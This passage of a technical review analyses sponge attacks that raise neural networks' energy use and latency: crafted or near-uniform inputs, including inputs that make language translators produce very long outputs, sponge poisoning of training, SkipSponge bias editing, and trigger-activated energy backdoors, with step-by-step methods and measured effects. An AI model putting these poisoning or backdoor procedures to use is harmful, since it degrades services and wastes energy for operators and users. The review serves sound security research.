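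The introduction to the first version gives a higher figure for image networks, up to 8%. That seems to be a comparison with random noise, which leaves more zeros than photographs do. MobileNetV2 used 80.8 millijoules on noise and 8.3% more on sponge images.

Shumailov and colleagues used interval bound propagation to estimate the highest density any image could produce. The method lets every pixel vary over its full permitted range and calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value each unit could take. If both are zero after ReLU, no image can activate the unit. For ResNet-50, the upper bound on density across the whole network is 0.998, while the sponge images reached 0.885. This gap doesn't show that a much better attack exists, because the method checks each unit separately, and units that different images can activate may never all be active for the same image. The bounds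 for the three DenseNets are lower, between 0.81 and 0.86, and the sponge images for DenseNet-121 came within 0.003 of that network's bound.

Some classes of ordinary photograph consistently produced denser activations than others, often across several networks. On ResNet-18, greenhouses and howler monkeys were among the densest classes and spotlights among the sparsest. An attacker could therefore keep sending pictures from the dense classes instead of optimising inputs.

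Measurements on real hardware were less clear. On a CPU, Shumailov and colleagues found that sponge images raised MobileNetV2's energy use by 1.5%, and they needed 100 to 300 measurements per type of image to detect the difference reliably. They report a corresponding simulated increase of more than 7%, which matches the comparison with noise rather than the one with photographs, so the 1.5% may also be relative to noise. On a GPU, the readings varied by more than 15% as the chip heated and cooled. The later version of the paper reports a statistical difference on the GPU but also describes the differences as too small to observe reliably.

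### Why language models rose thirtyfold

The later version reports energy increases of about 30× for language models, mainly from longer token sequences. On one English-to-German translator, short ordinary inputs used 8.6 joules on a GPU, and sponge inputs with the same number of characters used 239 joules, a 28× increase. On the simulated zero-skipping chip, the increase was 31×. Ordinary GPU routines multiply scattered zeros like any other number, so the loss of zeros can't explain the nearly identical increase on the GPU.

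Shumailov and colleagues attribute the increase to three effects that build on each other. Unfamiliar strings break into more tokens than ordinary words. The translator generates its output one token at a time until it produces an end marker, and the search found inputs that delay this marker. Each step must take account of all the tokens so far, so total work can grow faster than the length of the text.

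The same pattern appeared in a commercial service, Microsoft's Azure translator. A genetic search guided only by response times found 50-character inputs that took up to 6 seconds, compared with about 1 millisecond for ordinary text. Some translations were thousands of characters long. The researchers could not measure Microsoft's energy use.

### Larger effects on accelerators built to skip zeros

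Krithivasan and colleagues attacked four networks: one for handwritten digits, two for the small photographs in CIFAR-10, and VGG16, a 16-layer network for ImageNet. They simulated the networks on Cnvlutin, the accelerator whose lanes skip zero activations independently. The bounded attack required the image to stay within the fixed distance of the original, while the unbounded attack allowed any valid image that kept the label.

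| Attack and hardware | Factor by which sparsity fell | Increase in latency | Increase in EDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded, Cnvlutin | 1.16–1.52 (average 1.25) | 1.12–1.43× (1.19×) | 1.18–1.67× (1.32×) |
| Unbounded, Cnvlutin | 1.55–1.82 (average 1.70) | 1.37–1.59× (1.48×) | 1.51–1.99× (1.79×) |
| White-box, SparCE | not listed here | 1.04–1.14× | 1.08–1.30× |

The sparsity factors describe the change in the share of zeros, so they overstate the change in work. In a network with 60% zeros, an attack that reduces sparsity by a factor of 1.70 leaves 35% zeros. The density rises from 0.40 to 0.65, which means 1.62 times as many values to process. Latency rises less because some of the running time doesn't depend on zeros. In one of the CIFAR-10 networks, the first layer took 26% of the time, and the attacker had no zeros to remove there because the layer worked directly on photographs, which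 contain almost none.

These inputs have a smaller effect on SparCE, the processor extension that jumps past redundant instructions, because SparCE saves less by skipping zeros. Krithivasan and colleagues attribute this to control instructions, such as those that update loop counters, which run whatever the activations are.

The lowest sparsity among the attacked images was 1.58 to 1.78 times lower than the lowest among the originals, so a system designed for the densest original image would not have covered these attacks.

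### From energy-delay product to energy

The EDP figures are easy to misread as increases in energy. If an attack raises both energy and running time by 20%, EDP rises by 44%. Dividing the increase in EDP by the increase in latency gives the increase in energy:

- Unbounded: 1.79 / 1.48 ≈ 1.21
- Bounded: 1.32 / 1.19 ≈ 1.11

Krithivasan and colleagues' attacks therefore seem to have raised energy use by about 20% on average without the bound and 10% with it. These are estimates, because dividing one average by another does not give the exact average increase.

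On SparCE, EDP rose by almost exactly the square of the factor by which latency rose, so energy and latency seem to have risen by about the same proportion, 4% to 14%.

### Attacking a network through a substitute

A black-box attacker cannot calculate gradients for the target network, but images made for one network often work on another. Krithivasan and colleagues optimised images on one CIFAR-10 network and gave them to three others with different architectures. The reduction in sparsity was only 10% to 12% smaller than when they attacked each network directly. The transferred images were less likely to keep their original labels, and accuracy fell by nearly 60%.

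The attack therefore has two stages. In the first, the attacker removes zeros using a substitute network and ignores the label. In the second, the attacker submits slightly different versions of the image to the target, uses the changes in its confidence scores to estimate the gradient for the label, and follows that estimate to restore the original label. The second stage changed sparsity by no more than 2%.

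With no limit on how much the input could be altered, the two-stage attack reduced sparsity by a factor of 1.43 to 1.67, slowed Cnvlutin by a factor of 1.24 to 1.5, and raised the energy-delay product (EDP) by a factor of 1.35 to 1.62. The main drawback for the attacker was the time required. For one of the CIFAR-10 networks, each image took 4.2 minutes, compared with 0.18 minutes for the white-box attack. The second stage also requires a large number of queries, which an operator might notice.

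Shumailov and colleagues found much weaker transfer on the larger ImageNet networks. Compared with ordinary photographs, images optimised for ResNet-18 raised the density by about 0.02 on DenseNet-121 and about 0.01 on ResNet-50. On MobileNetV2, images made for other networks lowered the density by about 0.01. They still left fewer zeros than random noise did, but a blind attacker might do just as well with carefully chosen photographs.

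### Why the two sets of results differ

The two papers have no network in common, so their results can't fully separate the causes of the difference in energy increase, but the published figures show that the simulator accounts for much of it. On ResNet-18, Shumailov and colleagues reduced the share of zeros after ReLU from 40.4% to 31.5%, a factor of 1.28, and energy rose by 3.1%. Krithivasan and colleagues' bounded attack reduced the share by a slightly smaller factor, 1.25 on average, yet energy rose by an estimated 11%.

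In the formula for the ceiling, the energy ratio is (1 − g) + g·d, where g is the share of dense energy that scales with activation density d. For ordinary images on ResNet-18, the ratio was 0.871 and the density 0.596, which gives a g of about 0.32. Only about a third of the simulated energy therefore depended on the zeros that ReLU produces. With the attack's density of 0.685, the formula predicts a ratio of 0.899, the figure that Shumailov and colleagues report.

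Memory traffic is the likely reason. The simulator makes pessimistic assumptions about how often data has to go back to DRAM, and DRAM accesses dominate its energy estimates. The traffic also seems to include values from before ReLU, which are rarely exactly zero. On ordinary photographs, ResNet-50 had a density of 0.867 across all values in the network, compared with 0.572 after ReLU.

Starting sparsity also matters. Krithivasan and colleagues' networks began with 48% to 74% zeros, while ResNet-50 had 43% after ReLU. But higher starting sparsity alone would not have closed the gap. If a network with 60% zeros had a g of 0.32, their average unbounded attack would raise its energy by about 10%, half the increase they seem to have found on Cnvlutin.

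The search was also less effective on the larger networks. Shumailov and colleagues put no limit on how strange their images could look, yet in six of their seven networks sparsity fell by a smaller factor than in any of Krithivasan and colleagues' bounded attacks. The norm objective may partly explain this, since it rewards larger activations instead of more nonzero ones. Depth probably matters too, because Shumailov and colleagues saw most of the change in density in the first few layers, and their deepest networks have more than 100 layers, compared with 16 in VGG16.

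### Can others reproduce the results?

te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek (2024), in *The SkipSponge Attack*, put the increase from sponge examples on image classifiers at no more than 3%. This is a summary of the original result, not a new measurement, and the 3.6% for DenseNet-121 slightly exceeds it. They had considered sponge examples as a baseline for their own attack but left them out, because they could not reproduce the results and the complete code was not public. They don't say which results they tried to reproduce or how far off they were. Shumailov and colleagues' later version announces the release of the examples, the attack code and the simulator, and te Lintelo and colleagues did use the simulator.

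In *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, Andreas Müller and Erwin Quiring report that they reproduced both attacks, using their own implementations on the same seven networks. On average across the networks, their densities differed from the published ones by 0.038 for the genetic search and 0.023 for the gradient search. Their genetic search worked better than the original, reaching a density of 0.668 on ResNet-18, where Shumailov and colleagues had reported 0.599.

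This is good evidence that the searches raise density, but weaker evidence for the energy figures, because Müller and Quiring measured only density. The larger increases reported by Krithivasan and colleagues may be harder to check, since Brachemi Meftah and colleagues list no public code for that attack.

The language-model results changed substantially between versions. The first version reports energy increases of up to 197×. Its ordinary sentences, taken from a grammar test, use 4.30 millijoules on the simulated chip at every length from 15 to 100 units. In the later version, ordinary sentences of length 15 use 505 millijoules, and the increase from the attack falls from 20× to 1.16×. The older language-model figures are therefore best ignored. The image results are practically the same in both versions.

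Müller and Quiring found that, for ResNet-50, the gradient search took 27 minutes per image and the genetic search took 51. If the attacker's machine draws 100 watts, the gradient search uses about 160,000 joules per image. In Shumailov and colleagues' simulation, the attack added 4.2 millijoules each time the network processed the image, so the victim would have to process it about 38 million times to waste as much energy as the attacker had used. Müller and Quiring avoided nearly all of the attacker's energy use with evenly coloured images, which they found leave few zeros without any gradient search.

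### Input attacks since 2020

Most later input attacks have had other targets. In Brachemi Meftah and colleagues' survey, which lists attacks up to early 2025, Müller and Quiring's is the only one after 2020 that uses the input alone to reduce activation sparsity in ordinary image networks. Others make a network run extra layers, keep more tokens, process more candidate objects or write longer outputs. According to the survey, Phantom Sponges (2023) found that object detectors often run close to the worst case for sparsity already, which makes them a poor target for sparsity attacks. The paper instead attacks the step that removes duplicate detections.

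These other targets are appealing partly because the possible increase is larger. Removing zeros can at most cancel the saving from sparsity, while a longer output adds work at every step until the system reaches a limit. Gu and colleagues' 2026 survey still lists activation sparsity among seven sources of latency.

*Energy Backdoor Attack to Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a more recent approach, in which the attacker builds a hidden response to a chosen trigger into a network while preserving its overall accuracy. Inputs that carry the trigger then produce fewer zeros. The attacker no longer has to search for a new alteration for each image, but needs control over how the victim's model is made.

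## Why flat images produce dense activations

When Müller and Quiring reran Shumailov and colleagues' genetic and gradient searches, they noticed that the resulting images had large areas of nearly uniform colour, as do the ordinary photographs that produce the densest activations. They traced the dense activations to the sequence of convolution, batch normalisation and ReLU that recurs throughout most image networks.

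An image's flatness score is the standard deviation of the pixels in a small window, averaged over every position of the window in the image. An image of a single colour scores 0. Across 1,000 random photographs and 100 images from each search, flatter images tended to produce denser activations on ResNet-18.

### From a flat patch to a non-zero activation

A convolutional filter multiplies each pixel in a patch by a weight and adds up the results. In a filter that responds to edges, the positive and negative weights largely cancel. For example, a 3-by-3 filter with the weights −1, 0 and 1 in every row gives a sum of 0 if every pixel in the patch is 0.5. If the patch brightens from 0 on the left to 1 on the right, the sum is 3, and if it darkens by the same amount, the sum is −3. A photograph full of edges therefore gives a wide spread of sums, while a flat image gives sums close to zero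 almost everywhere.

Some filters have weights that do not add up to zero, and these give the same non-zero sum all over a flat image. The spread is still narrow, but its centre is away from zero.

Batch normalisation comes next. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced it to make networks train faster. It works separately on each channel, meaning the output of one filter across the whole image. During training, it subtracts the channel's mean over the current batch of images and divides by the standard deviation, then rescales and shifts the result by learned amounts. At inference it uses stored values for the mean and variance, so that the output for one image doesn't depend on the others in the batch:

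bn(x) = γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

- x is the filter's sum at one position.
- μ and σ² are the channel's stored mean and variance.
- γ and β are the learned scale and shift.
- ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

ReLU then keeps the positive results and sets the rest to zero. The boundary is the value of x at which bn(x) = 0. Solving for x gives the zero threshold:

θ = μ − β√(σ² + ε) / γ

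If γ is positive, sums above θ produce non-zero activations and sums below it produce zeros. (Müller and Quiring leave out the case where γ is negative, which reverses the rule.) For example, a channel with γ = 1, σ² = 1, μ = −0.1 and β = 0.1 has a threshold of −0.2, ignoring ε. These values are fixed after training, so each channel's threshold is the same for every image.

Suppose that the sums in this channel follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero. For a varied image with a standard deviation of 1, about 58% of them lie above −0.2. For a flat image with a standard deviation of 0.1, the threshold is two standard deviations below the mean, and about 98% lie above it. The same flat image has the opposite effect on a channel whose threshold is 0.2:

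| Zero threshold | Non-zero, varied image | Non-zero, flat image |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 58% | 98% |
| 0.2 | 42% | 2% |

A flat image thus switches most channels almost fully on or off. If the two thresholds were equally common, both images would leave half the activations non-zero, so the attacker would gain nothing. If 70% of channels had the negative threshold, the varied image would leave 53% non-zero and the flat one 69%.

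The attack therefore depends on negative thresholds being more common than positive ones. Müller and Quiring calculated the thresholds for the first ten pairs of batch normalisation and ReLU in several networks and found that most were negative in common networks such as ResNet. They don't explain why training produces this imbalance.

The effect continues into the next layers because convolution and pooling mostly keep narrow distributions narrow. In ResNets, shortcut connections also help the attacker. They carry earlier ReLU outputs past a block of layers and add them to the block's batch-normalised result. Because ReLU outputs are never negative, a shortcut can turn a would-be zero into a positive value, but it can't do the reverse unless it also shrinks the image data.

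Müller and Quiring checked each step on ResNet-18. They compared 100 images from the gradient search with the 100 sparsest photographs in the ImageNet validation set and 100 images of random noise. In the first ten pairs, the gradient-search images gave each channel a narrower range of sums, with means closer to zero, and batch normalisation raised the share of positive values by more. The groups also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't show that flatness caused the extra density. A small training experiment adds some support. After further training on flat photographs, the negative thresholds rose slightly and the network produced more zeros on such images.

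### Costly images without a search

If a flat image is enough to produce dense activations, an attacker can skip the search. Müller and Quiring tried two ways of doing this. The first runs ordinary photographs through a network, measures the activation density for each and keeps those with the highest density. The second, called uniform sampling, draws every pixel from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2/255, or two brightness levels in an ordinary image file. The result looks like a plain grey or black rectangle.

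The mean brightness made very little difference, and the best values ranged from 0 to 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The slight variation between pixels lets the attacker make many different images, since an operator could easily spot the same one arriving repeatedly. Rounding the pixels to save the image in an ordinary file does not weaken the attack, because losing the variation would only make the image flatter.

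Müller and Quiring tested the same seven ImageNet classifiers that Shumailov and colleagues had attacked, using 100 images per method. For comparison, they measured 50,000 validation photographs and 50,000 images of random noise. The table gives the average density after ReLU.

| Network | All photographs | Noise | Near-uniform images | Densest photographs | Gradient search | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
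| ResNet-18 | 0.592 | 0.495 | 0.710 | 0.680 | 0.672 | 0.668 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.517 | 0.440 | 0.600 | 0.575 | 0.571 | 0.593 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.506 | 0.473 | 0.580 | 0.555 | 0.551 | 0.584 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.511 | 0.497 | 0.578 | 0.551 | 0.576 | 0.581 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.397 | 0.395 | 0.462 | 0.437 | 0.464 | 0.467 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.478 | 0.486 | 0.530 | 0.513 | 0.556 | 0.551 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.621 | 0.564 | 0.684 | 0.669 | 0.651 | 0.672 |

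Near-uniform images gave the highest activation density on three of the seven networks and came within 0.005 of the best method on three more. On the seventh, DenseNet-201, they raised the density by 0.052 over ordinary photographs, while the gradient search raised it by 0.078. The photographs that produced the densest activations beat the gradient search on all three ResNets and on MobileNetV2, but not on the DenseNets.

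These densities are best compared with each other, not with those in the earlier paper. On ResNet-50, Müller and Quiring measured a density of 0.517 for ordinary photographs, while Shumailov and colleagues had reported 0.572. The difference is as large as the gain from the gradient search on that network.

The two searches took between 23 and 136 minutes per image, depending on the network, whereas sampling a near-uniform image took practically no time and finding the densest photographs took about 1 to 8 seconds for each one kept. The last figure is the time for one pass through the validation set divided by the 100 photographs kept, so an attacker who kept only ten would spend ten times as long on each.

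Flat images still add little to the victim's energy use on hardware that saves little energy from zeros. In Shumailov and colleagues' simulator, about a third of ResNet-18's dense energy depends on the zeros after ReLU, so the ceiling formula estimates that raising the density from 0.592 to 0.710 would increase energy by about 4%. The increase would be 20% on a chip whose whole energy use scaled with density. Gu and colleagues call such images "free" sponge examples, a fair name given how little effort they take to make.

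Even the flattest images leave 29% of activations at zero on ResNet-18. One likely reason is that a flat image tends to switch off channels with positive thresholds. Müller and Quiring add that no single image suits every filter, and that the input influences activations less in deeper layers.

### Attacking a network without access to it

Both kinds of image also work on networks other than the one the attacker used to choose them. Near-uniform images need little selection, since only their mean brightness varied between networks. For photographs, Müller and Quiring measured how similarly two networks rank the whole validation set by density. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The average across pairs of networks was 0.636. Ignoring ties, this means that two networks agree on which of two photographs produces the higher density about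 82% of the time.

A blind attacker could therefore rank photographs by activation density on a freely available network and send the highest-ranked ones. Few people would find them suspicious. *Energy Backdoor Attack to Deep Neural Networks* points out that plain rectangles are easier to notice.

Flat scenes also occur without an attacker. Müller and Quiring mention underwater pictures of marine life and pictures with sky in the background. If a camera is usually pointed at the sky, a zero-skipping chip processing its images may use more energy than expected from tests on varied photographs.

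### Where the explanation may fail

All seven networks were trained on the same dataset and use batch normalisation followed by ReLU, so their agreement is weak evidence about other kinds of network. Even among networks of this type, flat images don't always increase density. *Energy Backdoor Attack to Deep Neural Networks* includes an independent test of near-uniform images on networks trained on smaller pictures. On ResNet-18, density rose from 0.588 to 0.643 with CIFAR-10 and from 0.592 to 0.675 with Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. On MobileNetV2 trained on CIFAR-10, density fell slightly, from 0.646 to 0.640, and the energy ratio fell from 81.4% to 80.3%. Training sets the thresholds, so the same architecture can respond differently when trained on other data.

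Flatness also doesn't explain all the variation between photographs. On ResNet-18, greenhouses are one of the densest classes even though they are full of detail, and spotlights are one of the sparsest even though they often appear against plain dark backgrounds. On DenseNet-201, random noise, which is nothing like a flat image, produced slightly denser activations than photographs did.

Ioffe and Szegedy note that batch normalisation is a single linear function once its stored values are fixed. An engineer can merge it into the preceding convolution, which gives new weights and an offset b. ReLU then keeps any weighted sum above −b. A network trained without batch normalisation has the same form, so flat images should still raise its density if most of its offsets are positive. The signs of the offsets depend on training, and Müller and Quiring did not test such a network.

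The available evidence does not show a general rule for how training affects the number of zero activations. In *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations*, Potgieter, Mouton and Davel (2025) trained two kinds of network with and without batch normalisation, four times each. In a small network for handwritten digits, batch normalisation led to fewer zeros in every layer but the last. In VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, it led to more zeros overall. They counted zeros on ordinary training images, so their results show how many zeros an attacker could try to remove, but not how many a flat image would remove.

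Without ReLU, a network has almost no zero activations for the attack to remove. In an experiment in *Spending Your Winning Lottery Better After Drawing It* (2021), pruned versions of ResNet-18 had between 29% and 66% zero activations with ReLU, depending on the layer and the amount of pruning. With the smoother Swish function, the share never exceeded 0.33%. When te Lintelo and colleagues replaced ReLU with LeakyReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small constant, simulated energy use came close to the worst case on ordinary inputs. A flat image can therefore add little to the energy such a network uses.

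Transformers that use ReLU have many zero activations that an attack could make nonzero. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022) reports that trained ReLU versions of a vision transformer and of the language model T5 have far more zeros than the roughly 50% typical of a network with random weights, and more than convolutional networks do. But transformers usually normalise with a mean and variance computed separately for each input, so a channel has no fixed zero threshold, and the argument about flat images doesn't directly apply.

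## Models altered so that ordinary inputs cost more

Training sets the threshold below which each channel outputs zero. An attacker who controls the training can therefore change the thresholds instead of searching for images that exceed them. Cinà and colleagues named this attack sponge poisoning. The poisoned model classifies about as well as a normally trained one but produces fewer zeros on every input, including harmless ones.

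The assumed setting for these attacks is outsourced training. A company without the hardware to train a network sends its data to a contractor, gets a model back and checks its accuracy on images the contractor has never seen. If the accuracy is good enough, the company deploys the model, although this check doesn't measure how much energy the model uses.

### A training loss that rewards activity

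Training repeatedly adjusts the weights w to lower a loss L, which measures the network's errors on the training set D. Sponge poisoning subtracts an energy term E for a subset P of the training samples, so the attacker minimises

Σ_D L(x, y, w) − λ Σ_P E(x, w)

where x is an image, y is its label and λ sets the weight of the energy term. For a sample outside P, the program takes an ordinary training step. For a sample in P, it also calculates how each weight affects E and moves the weights towards more activity as well as fewer errors.

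P held only 5% or 15% of the samples, but the attacker still has to change the training program, and adding doctored images to the data would not be enough. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues therefore class the attack as needing full control of training. Cinà and colleagues argue that a small P also suits federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model and each contributes some of the updates. However, their algorithm mixes the altered steps into a single training run, with no server that combines updates from separate participants.

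The energy term is a smooth count of the activations that are not zero:

E(x, w) = Σ_k Σ_j φ_(k,j)² / (φ_(k,j)² + σ)

Here φ_(k,j) is the j-th activation in layer k, and σ is a small positive constant. A zero activation adds 0 to the sum, and an activation whose square is much larger than σ adds almost 1. The norm that Shumailov and colleagues used for their sponge examples (called the ℓ2 norm) measures size instead. Three activations are enough to show the difference, with σ at 0.0001:

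| Activations | Not zero | ℓ2 norm | Smooth count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0 | 1 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 6, 0, 0 | 1 | 6.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 3 | 0.17 | 2.97 |

Doubling the only active value doubles the norm but gives a zero-skipping chip no extra work.

Rewarding large activations also conflicts with weight decay, a standard part of training that keeps weights small. When Cinà and colleagues used the norm as their energy term, the poisoned models used between 0.75 and 1.01 times as much energy as clean ones, so the attack mostly reduced energy use. One network's accuracy fell from 77% to 19%. The smooth count is compatible with weight decay because it scores many small activations almost as highly as many large ones.

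The smooth count rises most steeply at an activation of √(σ/3), which is about 0.006 when σ is 0.0001. The value of σ must be small enough that the count doesn't treat small activations as nearly zero, but if it is too small, the count is practically flat except just above zero, and its gradient is of little use for training. Cinà and colleagues chose values of σ between 0.0001 and 0.000001.

A unit whose output is exactly zero also has zero slope, so it contributes no gradient. This same obstacle limits input attacks. Poisoning probably gets around it because a filter uses the same weights at every position of every image, so a change that enlarges its small outputs in one place can also raise negative sums above zero elsewhere. An attacker who can alter only one image cannot change these shared weights.

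### How much energy sponge poisoning adds

Cinà and colleagues trained ResNet-18, with about 11 million parameters, and VGG16, with about 138 million, on three sets of small images: everyday objects (CIFAR-10), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and celebrity faces (CelebA). They estimated energy with Shumailov and colleagues' zero-skipping simulator. The table gives their results for the stronger settings of λ, from 2.5 to 10, with the energy term applied to 5% of the samples.

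| Network and data | Energy ratio, clean | Energy ratio, poisoned | Energy increase | Accuracy, clean to poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.749 | 0.915 | 22% | 92.3% to 90.6% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.689 | 0.889 | 29% | 88.0% to 87.6% |
| ResNet-18, GTSRB | 0.767 | 0.955 | 25% | 94.7% to 94.0% |
| VGG16, GTSRB | 0.708 | 0.948 | 34% | 93.3% to 90.9% |
| ResNet-18, CelebA | 0.673 | 0.975 | 45% | 76.2% to 78.7% |
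| VGG16, CelebA | 0.627 | 0.978 | 56% | 77.1% to 79.6% |

On the face images, the attack removed almost all of the saving. The largest possible increase for VGG16 was 59% (a ratio of 1/0.627), and the attack reached 56%. Most of the new activity came from ReLU and max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch. Convolutions almost never output an exact zero, so their activity had almost no room to rise.

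Tripling the share of samples in P added at most 1.6 percentage points to the increase. The strength λ mattered more, with increases ranging from 12% to 54% at λ = 1. Accuracy on the faces improved. Cinà and colleagues conjecture that activating more units lets the network use smaller weights, which makes its decisions smoother.

te Lintelo and colleagues reran the attack with the published code and found similar effects, with increases of 22.6% for ResNet-18 and 32.6% for VGG16 on CIFAR-10. It was not always stealthy. VGG16's accuracy on traffic signs fell from 88% to 74%, which any buyer would notice.

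Brachemi Meftah and colleagues found that poisoning raised simulated energy by only 0.6% to 2.4% in ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2, a small network for mobile devices, much less than in the original experiment. Part of the difference arises because their clean ResNet-18 had an energy ratio of 0.866 on CIFAR-10, which left room for an increase of at most 15%, compared with 34% in the original. But their attack also cancelled only 4% of the available saving, compared with two thirds in the original.

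Gentler training may explain the rest. *Energy Backdoor Attack to Deep Neural Networks*, whose clean networks have the same accuracies as those in the survey, used a learning rate of 0.001 for CIFAR-10, a hundredth of Cinà and colleagues' starting rate. With smaller steps, the energy term can change the network less. If this explanation is right, poisoning works much better on a network trained from scratch than on one given only light further training.

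### Raising the biases of a finished model

Sponge poisoning requires a complete training run. SkipSponge, the attack that te Lintelo and colleagues designed, starts from a finished model and edits only its biases, the offsets b that a layer adds to its weighted sums. A higher bias pushes more sums above zero. The attacker needs the model's weights and no more than 1% of the dataset, and works in five steps:

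1. Find the layers that create zeros, which were the ReLU layers in these experiments.
2. Mark the layer directly before each of them as a target.
3. Run a small number of samples through the model and record the values that each bias in a target layer helps to produce.
4. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of those values for each bias, and sort the biases so that the one with the most negative mean comes first.
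5. Raise each bias by a fraction of its standard deviation, check the model's accuracy and energy, and repeat. Undo the last change if accuracy has fallen too far, and stop if energy falls or the total increase reaches two standard deviations.

Suppose the sums that include one bias follow a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. About 16% of them are positive. Raising the bias by half a standard deviation makes 31% positive, and raising it by two standard deviations makes 84% positive.

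The attack begins with the first layers, which produce most of the gain. A convolutional layer uses one bias for a whole channel, so changing the bias of a 32-by-32 channel shifts 1,024 activations. Deeper layers add less because their channels are usually smaller and because the attack has often used up the permitted loss of accuracy by the time it reaches them.

The main experiments allowed an accuracy loss of five percentage points, and the attack used all of it on nearly every classifier. ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10, for example, fell from 92% to 87% for a 3.0% increase in energy. Te Lintelo and colleagues also attacked autoencoders, which compress an image and reconstruct it, and two generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce images. StarGAN changes a person's age or hair colour in a photograph, and CGAN draws digits. The next table shows simulated increases in the energy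 ratio.

| Model | SkipSponge | Sponge poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers, handwritten digits | 6.7–11.8% | 6.4–8.9% |
| Classifiers, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet | 1.4–6.5% | 13.6–38.6% |
| StarGAN | 4.8–5.3% | 1.4–1.5% |
| CGAN | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| Autoencoders | 8.7–13.1% | 2.7–7.1% |

Sponge poisoning is clearly stronger than SkipSponge on harder classification tasks, and it usually reduces accuracy less. SkipSponge does better on models that produce images. For these models, the SkipSponge attacker compares the altered model's images with the clean model's using a similarity score, where 1 means identical, and stops when the score falls to 0.95. Sponge-poisoned StarGANs scored 0.84.

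Human judges agreed with the score. Te Lintelo and colleagues showed 47 people StarGAN images from the clean model and from both attacked versions, and in 87% of answers they picked SkipSponge's image as closer to the clean one. The comparison somewhat favors SkipSponge, because sponge poisoning trains a new model, which can make good images that differ from the old one's. The result shows that SkipSponge changes the output less, which matters if the victim already has the original model to compare with.

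### Raising the cost only when a trigger appears

A higher electricity bill can reveal a model that uses more energy on every input. The attack in *Energy Backdoor Attack to Deep Neural Networks* reduces this risk by rewarding activity during training only on images that carry a trigger, a faint brightness gradient over the picture, and penalising it on clean images. The attacker adds the trigger to fewer than 5% of the training images.

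It is difficult to train a network to classify images correctly and be more active on marked images than on clean ones at the same time, so the attacker trains it in two phases. First, the network learns an extra class called "trigger", which forces it to tell marked images from clean ones. Then the attacker deletes that class, restores the marked images' true labels and trains the network further, so that it classifies them correctly while remaining more active on them.

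The effect is small. In simulation, processing images with the trigger used between 1.1% and 1.4% more energy than processing clean images on the same network. For MobileNetV2 on Tiny ImageNet, the backdoor raised energy use by 2.0% even without the trigger, so most of the increase did not depend on it. That model's accuracy fell from 72.7% to 69.4% on clean images and to 60.7% on images with the trigger.

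Some of the difference may come from reduced image contrast rather than the backdoor. Laying a smooth ramp over a photograph can reduce its contrast, and low-contrast images often produce denser activations in untampered networks too. The published comparison gives the clean network's energy use only for images without the ramp, so it can't separate the two causes.

### Phones, sensors and federated learning

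The results so far all come from one simulator of a chip that skips zeros. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning*, tried the attack on real phones. They poisoned MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3, applying the energy term to a quarter of the CIFAR-10 training samples. They then wrote an Android app that classified images continuously for roughly 25 to 40 minutes. To reduce interference, they put the phones in flight mode, closed other programs and dimmed the screen.

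On a phone with a Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 chip, the clean MobileNetV3 drained 16% of the battery, and the most strongly poisoned version drained 21%. For MobileNetV2, the drain rose from 16% to 20%. These look like increases of a quarter to a third.

The current and voltage readings from the same phone are evidence against this. With the strongest poisoning, MobileNetV3's average power rose by 12%, from 6.3 to 7.1 watts, but the run finished 9% sooner, so the model used only about 2% more energy. At a weaker setting it used about 4% less, and the poisoned MobileNetV2 used about 1% less than the clean one. Both instruments are crude. The battery gauge shows only whole percentages, and Wang and colleagues could not stop the phone from throttling when it got hot. But their readings differ so much that the experiment can't establish an energy increase of 25% or more.

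On an older Snapdragon 845, battery drain rose by two to three percentage points, while the energy calculated from current and voltage changed by no more than about 1%. Wang and colleagues suggest that newer phones may be more vulnerable because their chips contain better accelerators. This is plausible if the accelerators skip zero activations, but the zero-skipping phone chip they give as an example is a Samsung processor, not the Snapdragon they tested, and it skips zero weights rather than zero activations. A test by Paul and colleagues, also cited by te Lintelo and colleagues, suggests the opposite: on low-end phones, sponge poisoning lengthened inference by 13% on average and drained the battery 15% faster.

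Wearable devices seem a natural target, since they run small models all day on small batteries. In *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI*, Hasan, Zangoti and colleagues (2025) poisoned networks that use a phone's motion sensors to recognise activities such as walking. They report that energy use and inference time rose with the share of poisoned samples. Accuracy dropped markedly when 10% of the samples were poisoned, but recovered as the share increased.

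Hasan and colleagues ran the models on a desktop PC with a gaming GPU, not on a wearable, and estimated energy with the software package CodeCarbon. Some readings were zero because the models used too little energy for the package to register. An ordinary dense GPU routine also should not run slower when fewer activations are zero. They call the differences in energy marginal and note that the clean model's starting point shifted between runs, so noise could account for much of the pattern.

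Attackers can also alter a model through federated learning. A participant can send crafted updates to the server, which merges them into the model that everyone runs. Encryption that protects participants' privacy also makes it hard to identify the attacker. On FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, such an attack can increase an accelerator's power by up to 17% and inference time by about 2%. If both happened together, energy per inference would rise by about 20%. Power figures for FPGA designs can come from a meter on the board or from the design software's estimate, so they are not always comparable with readings from a phone.

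### Finding a tampered model

A buyer could measure the energy ratio of a delivered model before deploying it. However, the six clean models of Cinà and colleagues had ratios between 0.627 and 0.767, depending on the network and the data, so the buyer would have to train a clean copy to know what ratio to expect. If the buyer sets a maximum ratio instead, the attacker can lower λ until the model just passes.

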